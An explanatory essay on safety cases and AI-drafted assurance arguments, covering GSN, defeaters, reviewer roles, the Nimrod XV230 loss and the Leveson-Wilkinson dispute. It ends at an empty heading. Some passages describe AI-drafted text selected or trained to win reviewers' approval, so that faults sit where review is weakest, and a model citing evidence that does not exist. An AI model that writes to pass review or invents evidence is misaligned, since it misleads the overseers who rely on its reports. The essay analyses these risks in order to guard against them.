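# AI-drafted safety cases and risk assessments that persuade their reviewers

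## What a safety case is and who reviews it

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In the nuclear, petrochemical and rail industries, an operator often needs a regulator to accept its safety case before it may build or run anything. Armed forces use safety cases too. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), distinguishes the case, which brings together all of a project's safety information, from the report, which summarises the case's arguments. A busy reviewer may know the case mainly through the report.

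In recent years, AI developers have adopted safety cases, and AI systems have begun to help write and check them. Both developments revive an old problem, which is that a document can satisfy its reviewers while the system it describes remains dangerous. Engineers faced this problem long before AI drafted safety cases, most painfully when the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in 2006.

### Design rules and safety arguments

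A regulator can prescribe how something must be built, down to the thickness of a pressure vessel's wall, and send inspectors to check compliance. Or it can set a goal and leave the operator to argue that its system meets that goal. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) links the move towards arguments to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, after which critics objected that design rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. Britain had formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still largely sets goals, and most of its licence conditions leave the specific arrangements to the dutyholder, the organisation responsible for safety.

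Under design rules the regulator has to know what "safe" requires, whereas under a safety case regime the operator does. The system then counts as unsafe until someone makes a convincing argument that it is safe. A safety case regime suits new technology, for which nobody can yet write good rules, but it makes approval a matter of judgement. Buhl and colleagues point out that firms can game either arrangement, since rules have loopholes and a subjective review will sometimes pass an inadequate case.

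It is hard to establish whether safety cases make systems safer. The main study of their effectiveness relied on a literature review and interviews with practitioners. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the evidence for their value poor. They do not conclude that safety cases fail, and they add that most other safety activities also lack good evidence of their value.

### The parts of a safety case

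A safety case makes a top-level claim about the whole system. The author breaks this claim into narrower ones until a test result, a log or an analysis can support each one. The assurance argument is the chain of claims and reasons that links this evidence to the top-level claim. The author also states the context in which the claims hold and the assumptions that the argument relies on without proving.

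Suppose that a software company wants its engineers to use an AI coding assistant, a program that writes and changes code on request. A drastically shortened safety case for this invented company could look like this:

- Claim 1: The assistant is acceptably safe for engineers to use on the company's internal code.
  - Context: The assistant reads code, proposes changes and runs tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer with no customer data on it.
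  - Assumption: The company has identified every serious way in which the assistant could do harm.
  - Strategy: Deal separately with flawed code that reaches customers and with actions outside the sandbox.
    - Claim 2: The assistant's code brings no serious security flaw into the company's products.
      - Claim 3: An engineer reads and approves every change before it goes in.
        - Evidence: Six months of approval records.
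      - Claim 4: The finished code contains no flaw that the company's scanning tool can detect.
        - Evidence: The scanning tool's reports.
    - Claim 5: The assistant cannot alter anything outside the sandbox.
      - Evidence: A report by the security team, which spent a week trying to break out.

Engineers often draw such trees in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. A claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. A strategy, which explains how the lower claims support the higher one, appears in a parallelogram. A piece of evidence is called a "solution" and appears in a circle, and an assumption appears in an oval marked with an A. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 figure that three-quarters of all UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case.

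A tree makes an argument easier to follow and so easier to dispute, but the argument can still be false. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), which maintains the notation, states that GSN only documents what an author asserts. The coding-assistant tree would look just as orderly if the security team had never tried to break out of the sandbox.

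### Defeaters

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in an assurance argument. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) sorts defeaters by which of these they attack, and the coding assistant illustrates each kind.

Claim 5 is that the assistant cannot alter anything outside the sandbox. A defeater for this claim would be "Unless the assistant can edit a build script that later runs on the company's main servers." If such a script exists, the claim is false. Goodenough calls this a rebutting defeater.

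The scanning tool's reports support Claim 4. An undermining defeater for this evidence would be that the tool skipped the oldest part of the code, which is in a language it cannot read. Claim 4 could still be true, but the reports would no longer give much reason to believe it.

Claim 2 is inferred from Claims 3 and 4, and that inference can fail even when all the evidence is sound. An engineer may approve every change and the scan may find nothing, while the product still has a serious flaw. Goodenough observes that static analysis, which examines code without running it, misses errors of timing, design and specification. The engineer may miss them too, since she may approve forty changes in an afternoon. A defeater for the inference would be "Unless the code has a design flaw that the tool cannot detect and the engineer does not notice." Goodenough calls this an undercutting defeater, though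 other writers use "undercutting" differently. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a stricter style of safety case, applies it to evidence too weak to support the confidence required of it.

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a procedure in which an open defeater leaves the claim it targets unsupported, along with the claims that rest on it, up to the top claim. A single unanswered question about build scripts would therefore keep the whole coding-assistant case open. The company could investigate and show that the doubt is unfounded. If the doubt proves right, the company has to change the argument and perhaps the assistant itself, or openly accept the flaw as a small remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) likewise treats a case as incomplete until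 its writers have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

In practice, nobody can list every possible doubt about a safety case. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 46 papers and found that engineers document these doubts, called defeaters, inconsistently, often without noting who raised them or why someone dismissed them. It warns that this opacity lets firms game audits and project false confidence. A long list of defeaters marked "resolved" can make a safety case look more thorough than it is.

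### Author, risk owner, assessor, regulator

The team that installed the coding assistant would probably write its safety case. Its members see nearly everything, including the settings, the tests that failed the first time, and the worries that someone mentioned in a meeting and then dropped. They want approval so they can finish the job.

The owner of the risk is the person or organisation that answers for the harm if the system fails. Here that is the company's management. In the British nuclear industry it is the site licence holder, to whom ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* assigns "primary responsibility". The owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Managers see a summary, a budget and a launch date. They want the system in use and a decision they can defend afterwards.

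An independent assessor did not write the case and should have no stake in its success. Under guidance from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), an independent safety auditor can enter other companies only if the contract allows it. This would matter a great deal for the coding assistant, since the company most likely bought the underlying model from an AI developer. The assessor could inspect the sandbox and never learn what the developer's own tests had found. A good assessor wants to find the weak points, but one who depends on the same client for next year's work also has a reason to find fewer of them.

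An independent auditor may also check only the review process, not the safety case itself. In *SMP12*, an MOD procedure from 2007 that has since been archived, subject experts reviewed the safety case report against their own knowledge, while the Independent Safety Auditor provided assurance of the process. An auditor in that role can correctly confirm that every review took place even if all the reviewers missed the danger.

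The regulator acts for the public and can refuse permission. A nuclear plant has one, though an internal coding assistant probably would not. Regulators want to prevent harm, treat applicants consistently and get through their caseload. They tend to see only what the applicant submits, so they know less than the applicant does. Buhl and colleagues expect this gap to be especially wide in AI, because developers have more and earlier information about their systems and some of their know-how is hard to write down. The same body may also hold several roles. In the internal process that Buhl and colleagues sketch, one AI company writes the case, reviews it and makes the decision. External review, by people outside the organisation that wrote the case, is meant to correct for this.

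SCSC says that reviewers usually know less about the system than the author does, and too often have to do "industrial archaeology" just to uncover the argument. Its standard orders their work by difficulty. Reviewers start by understanding the argument, then look for structural faults such as circular reasoning or unsupported claims, then check whether the author has explained each step. They challenge the argument itself and audit the evidence last. Software can do some of the structural checks, but noticing that a relevant fact is missing takes deep knowledge of the field. A well-presented document gives little help with this. For example, nothing in the tree above points to a build script.

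### How AI developers came to safety cases

The companies that build the most capable AI systems began with safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each would require. By late 2024, 16 companies had committed to publishing one and four had done so, according to Buhl and colleagues. A framework covers all of a company's leading systems but does not by itself show that a particular system is safe enough to release. Buhl and colleagues proposed safety cases for this purpose. In their illustrative sketch, the developer argues that its system is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The developer defines risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million or more.

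The UK government's AI Security Institute started a research programme on safety cases in 2024, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their frameworks. Some developers also publish risk reports, which assess the dangers their models pose in a looser form than a safety case. Specialists from the older industries doubt how well the method has transferred to AI. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases concentrate on the moment of release, and that developers in effect call a system safe because they found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft makers, by contrast, build their argument from design decisions taken years before the first test flight. Feakins and colleagues fear that, without that history, an AI safety case could be "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everyone had already decided.

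An AI system can write the text of a safety case. It can propose hazards or defeaters, a use that *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explored with an OpenAI model. It can produce evidence, for instance by writing and grading the tests that another AI system has to pass. It can also review the finished argument, a task that *LLMs as Judges* (2025) studied. If the coding assistant's developer used one model for all of these tasks, the same blind spots would affect the argument, the evidence and the review.

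Even drafting, the most modest of these uses, may have a drawback. Habli and colleagues raise the possibility that safety cases work partly because writing one makes engineers understand their system better, and that automation would remove this benefit. If they are right, a company that had a machine draft its safety case could understand its own assistant less well than if its engineers had written the same text.

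### Three ways a document can mislead

A safety case might omit, for quite different reasons, the build script that would let the coding assistant reach the company's main servers.

The author may know about the script and leave it out. This is deliberate deceit, and an investigator with access to messages and test records may be able to prove that the author knew. Alternatively, the author may have made an honest error because they never thought of build scripts, in which case the natural remedy is a second reader with different experience.

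Selection can also cause the omission. Suppose that an AI system drafts ten versions of the section on the sandbox, and the author submits the one that seems most likely to pass without questions. Mentioning build scripts invites a question about them, so the author chooses a version that leaves them out. This removes the only clue a reviewer could have followed, even if no one lied or understood what the discarded sentence implied. Training can have the same effect on a larger scale if a developer rewards a model for text that reviewers rate highly. Human consultants do the same when they reuse the wording that got the last case accepted.

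Errors in text selected for reviewers' approval are harder to catch than honest mistakes. Honest mistakes occur in many places, including where reviewers look. Selection for approval removes the faults that reviewers notice, so the remaining faults are concentrated where the review is weakest. Asking the same reviewers to rate more drafts may only strengthen this effect.

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and accept evidence for a conclusion one already holds. Safety cases are prone to it because their authors start from the claim that the system is safe and then look for support. Habli and colleagues dismiss some criticisms of safety cases as resting on false premises, but they consider the criticism about confirmation bias credible. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that developers generate doubts about their own case and pursue them vigorously.

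Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. The engineer who approves her fortieth change of the afternoon with barely a look shows it, and so does an assessor who relies on an AI reviewer's favorable verdict instead of reading the evidence. The same person can also have both automation bias and confirmation bias. An author who already believes that the assistant is safe, and who asks an AI system for a list of hazards, will see little reason to question a short list.

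## The Nimrod safety case and the dispute over confirmation bias

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 was supporting NATO troops over Helmand Province in Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave described its last minutes in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry. Within 90 seconds of refuelling in mid-air, the crew received two almost simultaneous warnings, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist in another bay. The cabin lost pressure, and a camera operator reported flames from the rear of the starboard engines. The pilots turned for Kandahar airfield. Six minutes after the first warning, a nearby Harrier crew saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. All 14 people on board died.

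Haddon-Cave, then a barrister and later a judge, spent two years investigating the loss at the Defence Secretary's request. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the accident was avoidable, and that the best opportunity to avoid it had been the Nimrod's safety case, which officials had accepted before the aircraft's last flight.

### A hot duct in a bay where fuel could pool

A Nimrod crew could shut down an engine in flight and restart it with hot air from another. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Risk management*, the cross-feed duct carrying this air ran close to congested fuel piping, along the bottom of a bay where leaked fuel could pool. Haddon-Cave put the temperature of the hot pipes at 400 degrees. The crew could not reach the compartment, which had no automatic fire-extinguishing system.

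*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the training firm Parallel's reprint of the review's executive summary, traces the danger to three design decisions over two decades. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning pack to it in about 1979 and fitted permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling or, less probably, from a leaking pipe coupling. He could give only probabilities because fighting nearby had cut short the examination of the crash site and most of the wreckage later disappeared.

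Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the people around them came to treat the leaks as normal. In November 2004, the hot duct to the air-conditioning pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Three organisations were supposed to be completing a safety case for the whole fleet at the time.

### The author, the customer and the adviser

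BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, which began in 2001. Its customer was the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed support for the fleet. The project team carried out the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Regulations required a safety case for military aircraft from September 2002.

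BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", meaning that nobody had yet shown them to be under control, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, including Hazard H73, the risk of a fire at the hot duct. For many of the open hazards, BAE Systems only vaguely recommended further work.

The company handed over its work at meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that it misled the project team and QinetiQ into thinking the task was complete, and that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, in *The Independent*, quotes his findings about individual managers. One had been prepared "to draw a veil over the incomplete nature of the work", and cared less about completeness because he assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway". He therefore appears to have hidden the unfinished work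 without believing that this hid a danger.

The project team could have found this out from BAE Systems' reports, but did not read them carefully. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task without adequate supervision. Haddon-Cave recalled in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, that the customer signed off the supposedly finished case "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon".

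The project team then had to decide what to do about the outstanding risks, and it rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had graded an explosion in that bay "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The "Tolerable" rating may have been the most damaging step, because a reader who sees an empty box in a hazard log at least knows that someone still has work to do, whereas "Tolerable" looked like the result of an analysis.

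QinetiQ should have stopped this. It never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, where he asked no intelligent questions. It then signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Because the roles were so vague, each organisation could assume that another had done the checking.

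H73 was in the log, and anyone who counted the open entries would have known that the work was unfinished. The people who presented the safety case left this out and the people who read it missed it, with deadly results. Because the hazard had already been logged, we can learn less from Nimrod about hazards that no one has imagined, which may be the harder problem for AI.

### The twelve shortcomings, with a machine as author

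Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod case had much in common with other military safety cases, and he listed twelve general shortcomings. He wrote long before language models could draft safety cases, so we can only infer what would have changed if engineers had given their documents to a capable model and asked it to write the case.

The safety cases Haddon-Cave saw were too long, often because consultants wanted to justify an invoice or give the report what he called a "thud factor". An AI author would probably make this worse. The time people needed to write each page used to limit the length somewhat, but an AI can add pages with almost no human effort. A company could just as easily ask for ten pages, but it won't while it expects a thick report to impress the reviewer.

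The same change would ease the complaint about disproportionate cost. Haddon-Cave said that the manufacturers spent four years on the first Nimrod safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds, and Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for a second one at more than £3 million. However, cheaper drafting does not reduce the time needed to read a safety case. Unless the savings go to the reviewers, they will have more text to read in the same number of hours.

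Obscure language is the failing a model could most easily fix, because it can rewrite a dense paragraph so that a pilot or a minister can follow it. A small drawback is that readers may follow a clear sentence calling the duct's risk tolerable without realizing that they don't understand the risk, whereas they would notice if a dense page confused them.

Safety cases also gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. An AI author that relied on the ratings in the log would largely repeat this problem. It could sort hundreds of hazards by severity in seconds, but it would have misplaced H73, which had no rating at first and a wrong one later. To avoid this, the model would have to check the ratings by working out what happens when fuel meets a very hot pipe, which a current model may well manage if someone asks it to.

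Two of the complaints concern old aircraft. Engineers turned their safety cases into searches through decades of design papers, and then described the aircraft as designed, ignoring wear and age. A model would make the search much easier. If someone supplied thirty years of leak reports, it could also compare them with the drawings and identify how close the leaks were to the duct, which would be a real gain. With the design papers alone, it would still describe the aircraft as designed, only more quickly.

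Haddon-Cave was especially critical of outsourcing, and said that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the documents in back offices. None of the aircrew or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, helped draw up the safety case, and very few knew it existed. A language model has no first-hand experience of the aircraft either, and an organisation could even more easily use one without talking to anyone who does. But a small in-house team with a model might no longer need consultants, and could spend the time it saved with the aircrew and engineers at Kinloss. Whether AI makes outsourcing worse depends on which of these the organisation chooses.

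AI drafting would probably worsen the problem of safety cases written only for compliance. Many safety cases followed the same mechanical format, and secretaries at some consultancies had prepared them. Language models are especially good at filling in a familiar format with appropriate sentences, so a team that wants only to satisfy a requirement now has a very good way to do it. Auditors who examine only the process would find every section present and every form complete. They would still be the ones choosing to audit the process rather than the aircraft, whether or not an AI wrote the safety case.

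Haddon-Cave called many safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because their writers argued that a system was safe rather than asking what could make it unsafe. He added that they tended to produce the answer the customer or designer wanted. A request to "write the safety case for the Nimrod" already implies that answer, and a helpful model will supply reasons for it. An obvious one would be the Nimrod's thirty years of flying, which was weaker evidence than it looked because permanent refuelling equipment had been on board for only about half of that time and the RAF had begun to use its Nimrods much more heavily in the late 1990s. The same model will also search for defeaters if asked, so the wording of the task may matter more here than the choice of author.

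Finally, finished safety cases sat unused on shelves. AI could help most with this problem. A system that monitored incident reports could keep checking a safety case against new events and flag any claim that no longer held. When the duct burst on XV227 in November 2004, while the Nimrod case was still in progress, such a system could have linked the incident to H73 the same day and warned the project team. Someone with the authority to ground an aircraft would still have had to read the alert.

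The misleading handover was a different kind of failing, because managers decided what to disclose. An AI author might have put the number of open hazards on the opening slide, but the managers could have deleted it. An AI reading the full reports for the customer would have had more effect, because it could have counted the open hazards before the meeting. But QinetiQ's representatives signed off reports they had not read, and people who do that may also sign off an AI summary without reading it.

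### The Risk Case

Haddon-Cave recommended that the MOD keep the concept of a safety case but rename the document a "Risk Case", so that its writers would set out to manage risk instead of assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise Risk Case for its whole life, supported by a single risk register. The armed services and their regulator would write it themselves, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft.

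He summed up the style he wanted in six principles with the acronym SHAPED. A Risk Case should be:

- succinct
- home-grown, meaning that the organisation's own people write it
- accessible
- proportionate to the risk
- easy to understand
- document-lite, with as little paper as the job allows

The change of definition went further than the change of name. The MOD's standard had asked for a "compelling, comprehensive and valid case" that a system is safe. Haddon-Cave proposed replacing this with "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", is the British legal test that requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until further reduction would no longer be reasonable. Having to be compelling gives an author a reason to leave out awkward facts, whereas an author who has to confirm that risks are under control must at least name the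 risks.

John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had pressed for a similar change, and Haddon-Cave shared their concerns. They wanted authors to argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that "the system is safe", and to mark where more work was needed. One of the traps Kelly had described for authors is the "apologetic" safety case, in which the author admits that something does not quite work as intended and then explains why this is acceptable, because a redesign would cost too much. A language model can produce such an explanation for almost any defect.

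Another of Kelly's traps was the illusion of pictures, in which complex coloured diagrams make both the maker and the viewer overconfident. Haddon-Cave had seen GSN drawings that were yards long. He also warned that, because the top goal in such a drawing is that the system is safe, people can end up shaping the argument to reach that conclusion.

SHAPED was a sensible response to documents that nobody could read, but it would be a weaker test of documents that AI has drafted. Four of its criteria (succinct, accessible, easy to understand and document-lite) describe the text, and a model can meet them on request whether or not anyone has examined the aircraft. A short, clear case is now weaker evidence that someone thought hard about what mattered than it was when consultants wrote at great length. Home-grown and proportionate remain better tests, because the first concerns who did the work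 and the second requires a judgement about which risks are large.

In his December 2009 statement on the *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave noted that the MOD had accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. The MOD still uses the old name, "Safety Case", in its guidance, and defends written cases partly because they preserve knowledge when staff move on. By 2017 Haddon-Cave was calling safety cases "invaluable" if properly used, though he said they could become a "comfort blanket".

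### Objections to the review's account

The coroner who held the inquest into the deaths reached a different conclusion from Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. He also recommended that the Nimrod fleet stop flying until certain repairs were complete, and said that the MOD had a "cavalier approach to safety". Haddon-Cave wrote that the coroner's finding on the fuel did not fit the evidence and that the recommendation misunderstood ALARP. He attributed the MOD's problems to "structure, culture, and procedure" rather than indifference, though he also called the project team "sloppy and complacent".

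The dispute over where the fuel came from has some bearing on Haddon-Cave's claim that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss. If the team had responded to H73 by replacing leaky couplings, an overflow during refuelling could still have reached the duct. The claim is much stronger if the team would have dealt with the heat source, by insulating the duct or ordering crews not to use it, because the origin of the fuel would then hardly have mattered. Haddon-Cave also made this claim with hindsight. In 2004, H73 was one of many open entries in the log, and the people who read it did not know which entries would lead to deaths.

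Hugh Pennington, writing in the *London Review of Books*, had no doubt that the inquiry was independent, because of its conclusions and because it named the incompetent. His article, *Normalisation of Deviance*, also pointed out that the inquiry had no statutory powers, sat in MOD premises and used some staff on loan from the ministry.

Haddon-Cave's decision to name those he criticised is open to dispute. Air accident investigators normally avoid assigning blame, partly so that witnesses will speak freely. Haddon-Cave wrote that he criticised organisations and individuals by name only where it was "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest", according to SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review*. Readers who remember the names may underrate the pressure those people were under. *The Nimrod Review* also describes the MOD logistics organisation's pursuit of a 20% cut in its output costs over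 five years, and a 1998 airworthiness report that had already raised concerns about low manning and declining experience. Even a better safety case would have gone to managers who were short of money and engineers.

### Leveson's objection

Some specialists drew a harsher lesson from Nimrod and blamed the safety case method itself. The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defined a safety case narrowly as an argument for why a system is safe. Her objection follows from this definition, since an author whose job is to show that a system is safe is especially prone to confirmation bias.

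The coding assistant from the previous section shows how the wording of a task can do this. If the security team is asked to show that the assistant cannot leave its sandbox, they will report a week of failed attempts to break out. If the same people, with the same knowledge and honesty, are asked how the assistant might reach the company's main servers, they will start listing everything that connects the two, and may get to the build script.

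Leveson also thought that the bias could spread to the reviewer. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Andrew Rae summarised her as suggesting that safety cases lead a regulator into "the same mindset" as the people who present the evidence, when it should be their adversary. The regulator usually starts with the author's account, including its order and list of hazards. This part of the objection applies directly to AI, because a reviewer can follow the author's reasoning with less effort when a machine-drafted argument is clear than when it is clumsy.

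Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, was sceptical. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), he described the original meaning of the term as a loop in which a person believes something, acts and experiences the world as if it were true, and ends up believing it more. He was unsure how much of this applied to system safety, but thought it was much less than people had suggested. In the other thread, he asked why, if the bias was such a problem, designated engineering representatives (DERs) in civil aerospace did not suffer badly from it. These engineers approve design data on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and many of them work for the manufacturer. It is a good question, though they mostly check designs against detailed rules and so have less room to adopt the author's view than someone who must judge an open-ended argument.

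Ladkin's loop nevertheless describes the Nimrod fairly well. Its managers believed the aircraft was safe, treated leaks as routine, and grew more confident as it kept returning from flights. Chris Hobbs went much further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), writing that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

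Nimrod supports only part of Leveson's objection. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" was confirmation bias, and it helps to explain why so many people were content with so little. But BAE Systems' engineers listed H73 and left it open rather than inventing a reason to close it. The bias had its effect afterwards, when managers concealed the gaps and the project team filled one of them with a rating of "Tolerable". *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, from the MIT Energy Initiative, goes too far in reporting that the review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave condemned a culture of "paper safety", but he also wrote that this safety case would have saved the aircraft if people had done it properly.

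### Wilkinson's reply

Peter Wilkinson helped develop the British offshore safety case regime after the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster of 1988 and later designed Australia's offshore safety authority, so he had a professional stake in the dispute. His reply to Leveson, a review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, first appeared in December 2011.

He accepted that confirmation bias was an important problem, but argued that British and Australian offshore regulators existed to challenge the safety case rigorously and that Leveson had paid too little attention to what a good regulator adds. He also argued that the difficulty she saw in proving safety applied equally to prescriptive rules, because a rule implies that whoever follows it will be safe. In practice regulators use both safety cases and prescriptive rules, as Lord Cullen, the judge who led the Piper Alpha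 inquiry, had recommended.

Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil and gas, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source for this and that the published North Sea figures did not support it. He was right to ask for a source, but the figures he cited started only in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they could not show what the regime had changed.

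Leveson had also cited American nuclear submarines as a success for a different approach, based on detailed rules. Wilkinson thought this a poor comparison, because one navy runs a fairly uniform fleet with only a few classes of submarine, whereas many oil companies run offshore platforms that are almost all different. Detailed rules suit the submarines because the navy can write them once and apply them many times. In this respect, AI developers look more like the oil companies.

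Wilkinson also thought that Leveson relied too heavily on Nimrod, which he called "a seriously flawed safety case model". The MOD was Nimrod's customer and operator and regulated its airworthiness, so no outside regulator could reject the safety case. Haddon-Cave's main structural remedy was to create an independent airworthiness authority. Wilkinson and Haddon-Cave therefore largely agree that independent regulation was missing, but this means Wilkinson's defence covers only safety cases that a strong regulator will read. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence on regulatory culture as a separate criticism of the method and attributes it to a 2011 work by Steinzor. An AI company that writes, reviews and approves its own safety case is closer to the MOD of 2004 than to a North Sea operator.

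Wilkinson was less convincing when he wrote that mature regimes such as Britain's already understood these weaknesses and had mostly dealt with them. Haddon-Cave showed that Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which began reporting in 2001. Witnesses told Cullen that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. One of them, a senior railway inspector, called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". The project team accepted the Nimrod case a few years later, so understanding the weaknesses had not been enough to prevent them in Britain.

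### Little evidence either way

Wilkinson conceded that there were few rigorous studies, and neither side can settle the dispute with accident figures. Major accidents are rare and have many influences, and nobody can count the disasters that a safety case prevented. Figures for common injuries are no substitute, because a company with few sprained ankles may still be at high risk of an explosion.

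He complained that Leveson had given too little weight to the existing study, a 2003 report by the consultancy Vectra for Britain's safety regulator. Vectra found "good support" for the view that the offshore regulations improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before writing a safety case. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety culture improved, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The report reviewed literature on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of safety cases, so it does not show how many accidents companies had.

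Habli and colleagues, who work in the York tradition that produced GSN, reached their unflattering verdict on the evidence in 2020, well after this exchange. They explained that better evidence is hard to get because companies keep their safety cases confidential and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice so that researchers can compare the results. Safety cases cost money that could have gone to other safety work, so the useful question is whether they do more good than the alternative, such as strict industry-specific standards.

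To answer it, Habli and colleagues want researchers to explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and to compare that explanation with a rival one. They sketch a study of aircraft software in which some engineers would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the usual certification documents. Researchers would interview and observe the engineers to see which of them learned more about how software failures lead to danger, and would count safety incidents over five years of operation.

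They expect the answer might depend on how familiar the system is. A clearer, more rigorous argument might add very little for wheel-braking software in an ordinary piloted airliner, but it might reduce incidents for software that steers an unmanned aircraft around an airport on its own. They think that even there, formal notation and automation could make it harder for engineers to talk to each other, and could hide doubts that are difficult to express in symbols.

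## Studies of language models that draft and check assurance arguments

In 2020, Habli and colleagues could only speculate about how automation would affect safety cases. Since then, researchers have asked language models to write assurance arguments, search for defeaters and review finished cases. The models often do these tasks fairly well, but researchers have learned much less about whether using these tools gives people a more accurate idea of how safe a system is.

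### From template to finished tree

*Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. To save time, engineers often start from a pattern, which is a template taken from earlier successful cases that has blanks for the details. One goal in a pattern might read "Hazard H of system S is under control", with a symbol that means the engineer should repeat the goal for every hazard.

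Odu and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, fill in such patterns. The team rewrote each pattern as logical rules about which elements support which, and put these rules into a prompt with information about the system. The model then produced the goals, strategies and evidence of a complete argument. *SmartGSN* (2024) describes an online tool built on this method, in which the user can refine the result.

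The company with the coding assistant could do the same in an afternoon. It would give the model a description of the sandbox, a list of hazards and a pattern, and an engineer would correct the tree the model produced. If the list left out build scripts, the pattern would have no place for them, though a capable model might well suggest them if the engineer asked what was missing.

An argument pattern also requires evidence under every lowest-level claim, and a model can write a plausible entry whether or not the evidence exists. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night. The model replies that it is safe because of the car's infrared sensors, but the car has none.

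The generation studies from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since released much stronger models. Odu and colleagues found that the models they tested could follow a pattern but sometimes misunderstood relationships specific to it. They judged the models worse than human experts and recommended that people and models share the work. Odu, Belle and Wang later studied an autonomous driving system in *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*.

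In *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) compared drafts from two of these early projects with human-written cases. They scored the links between elements with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right links and penalises wrong ones. The drafts scored 0.18 in one collection and 0.50 in the other. But they contained counterparts to 99% and 75% of the human-written elements, so the researchers concluded that the drafts captured content more reliably than structure.

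Both halves of this conclusion are uncertain. Ikhwantri and Marijan paired each human element with a machine element without stating a minimum similarity, and the average similarity was only about 0.04 in one collection and 0.1 in the other, on a scale from 0 to 1. The high percentages may therefore show little more than that the model wrote enough elements to pair with the human ones. The original projects had published only the text of the elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan asked GPT-4o to reconstruct the links, and some of the errors in the links may come from that step.

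### The case for asking models for defeaters

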